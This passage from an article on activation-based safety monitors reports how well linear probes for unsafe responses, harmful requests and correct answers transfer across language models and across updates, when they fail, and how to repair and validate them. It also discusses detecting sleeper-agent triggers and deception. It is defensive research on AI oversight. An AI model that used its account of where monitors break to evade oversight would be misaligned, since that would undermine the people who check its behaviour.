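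A similar pattern appeared across sizes of Llama. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 94.8 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 96.0 that the larger model's own probe scored. The larger model's probe scored 50.5 on the smaller model, though the smaller model's own probe reached only 68.2.

### Models outside the original group

Bakker and Louizos then applied the selected probes to models they had not used in the selection. Each cell below gives the transferred probe's score, then the score of a probe trained on the target model.

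| Target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2 / 95.1 | 87.6 / 89.6 | in the original group |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0 / 85.6 | 72.6 / 86.9 | in the original group |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 73.1 | 52.4 / 78.7 |

On BeaverTails, the share kept above chance falls to 65 percent for OLMo, 37 percent for Gemma and 21 percent for GPT-OSS. These figures are rough because only 1 to 5 percent of these models' responses were unsafe, or about two to ten of the roughly 200 test responses in each run. One OLMo run had no unsafe responses, so Bakker and Louizos couldn't compute a score for it.

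The mathematics result for GPT-OSS is much more precise, and there the transfer clearly fails. The model's activations contain enough information to predict correct solutions with an AUROC of 78.7, yet the transferred probe does barely better than guessing. A second version with half as much training data gave almost the same result, at 53.1 against 78.5. In terms of the four kinds of agreement, the models share the information but not the arrangement that the probe relies on.

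GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. This could affect its geometry, but its training also differs from that of the other models. Whatever the cause, trivia probes still transferred to GPT-OSS very well, averaging 94.4 for the correct option. Success on one task therefore doesn't show that two models are compatible on another.

Changing the dataset as well as the model makes transfer harder. Probes trained on BeaverTails and applied to Toxic-chat responses from a different model scored 65.1, even with source calibration. A raw-activation probe tested on the new dataset but on its own model scored 72.7, so much of the loss comes from the data. For mathematics, using angles helped with the change of dataset. An angle probe trained on MATH and transferred to another model scored 70.5 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems,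 compared with 63.0 for a raw-activation probe used on its own model.

### Successors of the same model

Developers update a model far more often than they replace it with an unrelated one. An updated model starts from its predecessor's weights and so keeps most of its coordinates, which makes a copied probe much more likely to work. A probe that still works after an update is not evidence that independently trained models represent features the same way.

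Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged after routine updates, including quantization, LoRA and QLoRA. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by adding small trainable matrices to the existing weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

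| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 5 points | Probes that fell below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.2 to −0.6 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 54% | 14% |

Some monitors degraded much more often than others. Across all the updates, 57 percent of probes for personal information lost at least 5 points, compared with 8 percent of probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

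In most cases the updated models still contained the information, and new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It involves running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further test of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met the study's standard afterward. That standard was fairly lenient because a probe only had to regain half of what it had lost or return to 70. But the personal-information probes, which had lost 13 to 15 points, returned almost exactly to their original level.

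### How a copied probe can survive rotation

A probe can keep working surprisingly well after a larger update to its model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. He then copied each probe to two models built from the same base, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation here means fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

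The training prompts come from XSTest, which pairs safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones in similar words. For each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction differed by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. The AUROC of the copied probes still changed by no more than 2.7 points, and most of the changes were increases.

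The size of the angle helps explain this. In a simple model where both classes form equally round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. At 31 degrees, that is 86 percent. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, the successor's own probe scored 92.3, and losing 14 percent of the separation would lower this to about 89. The copied probe scored 90.3, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect its output. Between independently trained models, the angle is close to 90 degrees, so cos θ is close to zero and the formula gives a score near 50.

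Prompts like those in XSTest seem to be an easy case, since Duan also used them for the monitor that held up best, but they don't guarantee success. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, probes trained on XSTest lost 8 to 10 points if they used raw activations, but only 3 to 4 if they used angles across six layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the raw-activation probes lost 5 to 8 points and the angle probes lost about 1 point or less. Combining layers probably accounts for much of the improvement, because angles at single layers did no better than raw activations on the 7B model in most conditions.

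A monitor can also raise more false alarms on another model even if its AUROC is stable. If all the scores rise by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless requests score above the threshold. Tsatsos tested the probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous, taken from another benchmark. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones.

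### What does transfer say about multidimensional features?

A monitor compresses a model's activations into a single score, so it can work on two models that arrange a concept differently. Suppose a probe detects weekend days by adding up a day's angles to two anchors, "Saturday" and "Sunday". On an evenly spaced weekday circle, the sums are:

| Day | Sum of the two angles |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 51° |
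| Monday, Friday | 154° |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 257° |
| Wednesday | 309° |

If Tuesday and Thursday swap places in a second model, all seven sums stay the same, so the probe transfers perfectly even though the days are no longer in calendar order. The results of Bakker and Louizos are good evidence that models share structure relevant to these tasks, but they don't show that the models share a particular circle, curve or surface.

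Another of their experiments comes closer to testing shape. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the angles among the anchors within each model. They matched 21 percent correctly, compared with 0.16 percent for random matching. The models must therefore agree on much of the finer geometry among the anchors. Accuracy was lower between families, at 10 percent for BeaverTails and 5 percent for Toxic-chat, but still far above chance.

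However, the overall similarity between two models was a poor guide to whether a monitor would transfer. One measure of similarity was how strongly the two models' tables of anchor angles correlated. Across 90 comparisons, this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the average AUROC of the transferred probes. Linear CKA, another similarity measure, didn't predict transfer reliably either.

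Researchers could test a multidimensional feature by transferring a probe with more than one output. For weekdays, the probe would use angles to anchors that don't mention days to predict a position on the circle. If they trained it on five days in one model and it placed the other two in the correct gaps in a second model, that would be evidence that the models share the arrangement, which a yes-or-no monitor can't show.

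### Would a deception monitor carry over?

Bakker and Louizos didn't test deception, and their results for unsafe responses may not extend to it. Much of what makes a response unsafe is visible in its text, and every model has to represent that text's meaning to continue it. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model that wrote it represents as true. Two models can write the same false sentence when only one of them represents it as false, so a deception label from one model may be wrong for the other.

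"Sleeper agents" are models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Tsatsos recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic could detect the trigger from a single direction in the activations. The direction worked across sleeper agents built on the same base model but not across different base models. A direction copied between base models should fail simply because their coordinates differ, as the trivia probes did between Llama and Mistral, so this result doesn't show that the models represent the behaviour differently. A fair test would use anchors or a learned map, and would need examples in which each model is known to be deceptive.

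### What to check before relying on a transferred monitor

A transferred probe needs testing on labelled examples from the new model, because no measurement made without labels reliably predicts failure. Tsatsos found that the angle between the old and new directions didn't predict the loss in performance, and Bakker and Louizos found the same for CKA and the match between anchor angles. Testing the probe on other models, as in source calibration, helps in choosing a source model but didn't predict the failure on GPT-OSS.

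The threshold also needs to be set again, using the kind of requests the model will receive. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts from another benchmark. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would also help, because a probe that mostly responds to alarming words may transfer well without adding much to a text filter. On XSTest, the probes beat such a classifier by 15 to 20 points, but on the other benchmark the margin was as small as 3 points for one model.

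These checks reduce the work a transferred monitor saves. Estimating a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 8 points takes roughly 100 unsafe examples. If 5 percent of responses are unsafe, someone has to label about 2,000 randomly chosen responses to find them. Training a probe takes only a few hundred labelled examples, so a developer who has labelled enough to validate the old monitor could usually train a new one. Transfer is most useful as a stopgap during that labelling, or when the monitor's builders can't see the data it will run on. After an update to the same model, Duan's repair is a sensible first step if the developer has kept the old version and measures the repaired probe again.
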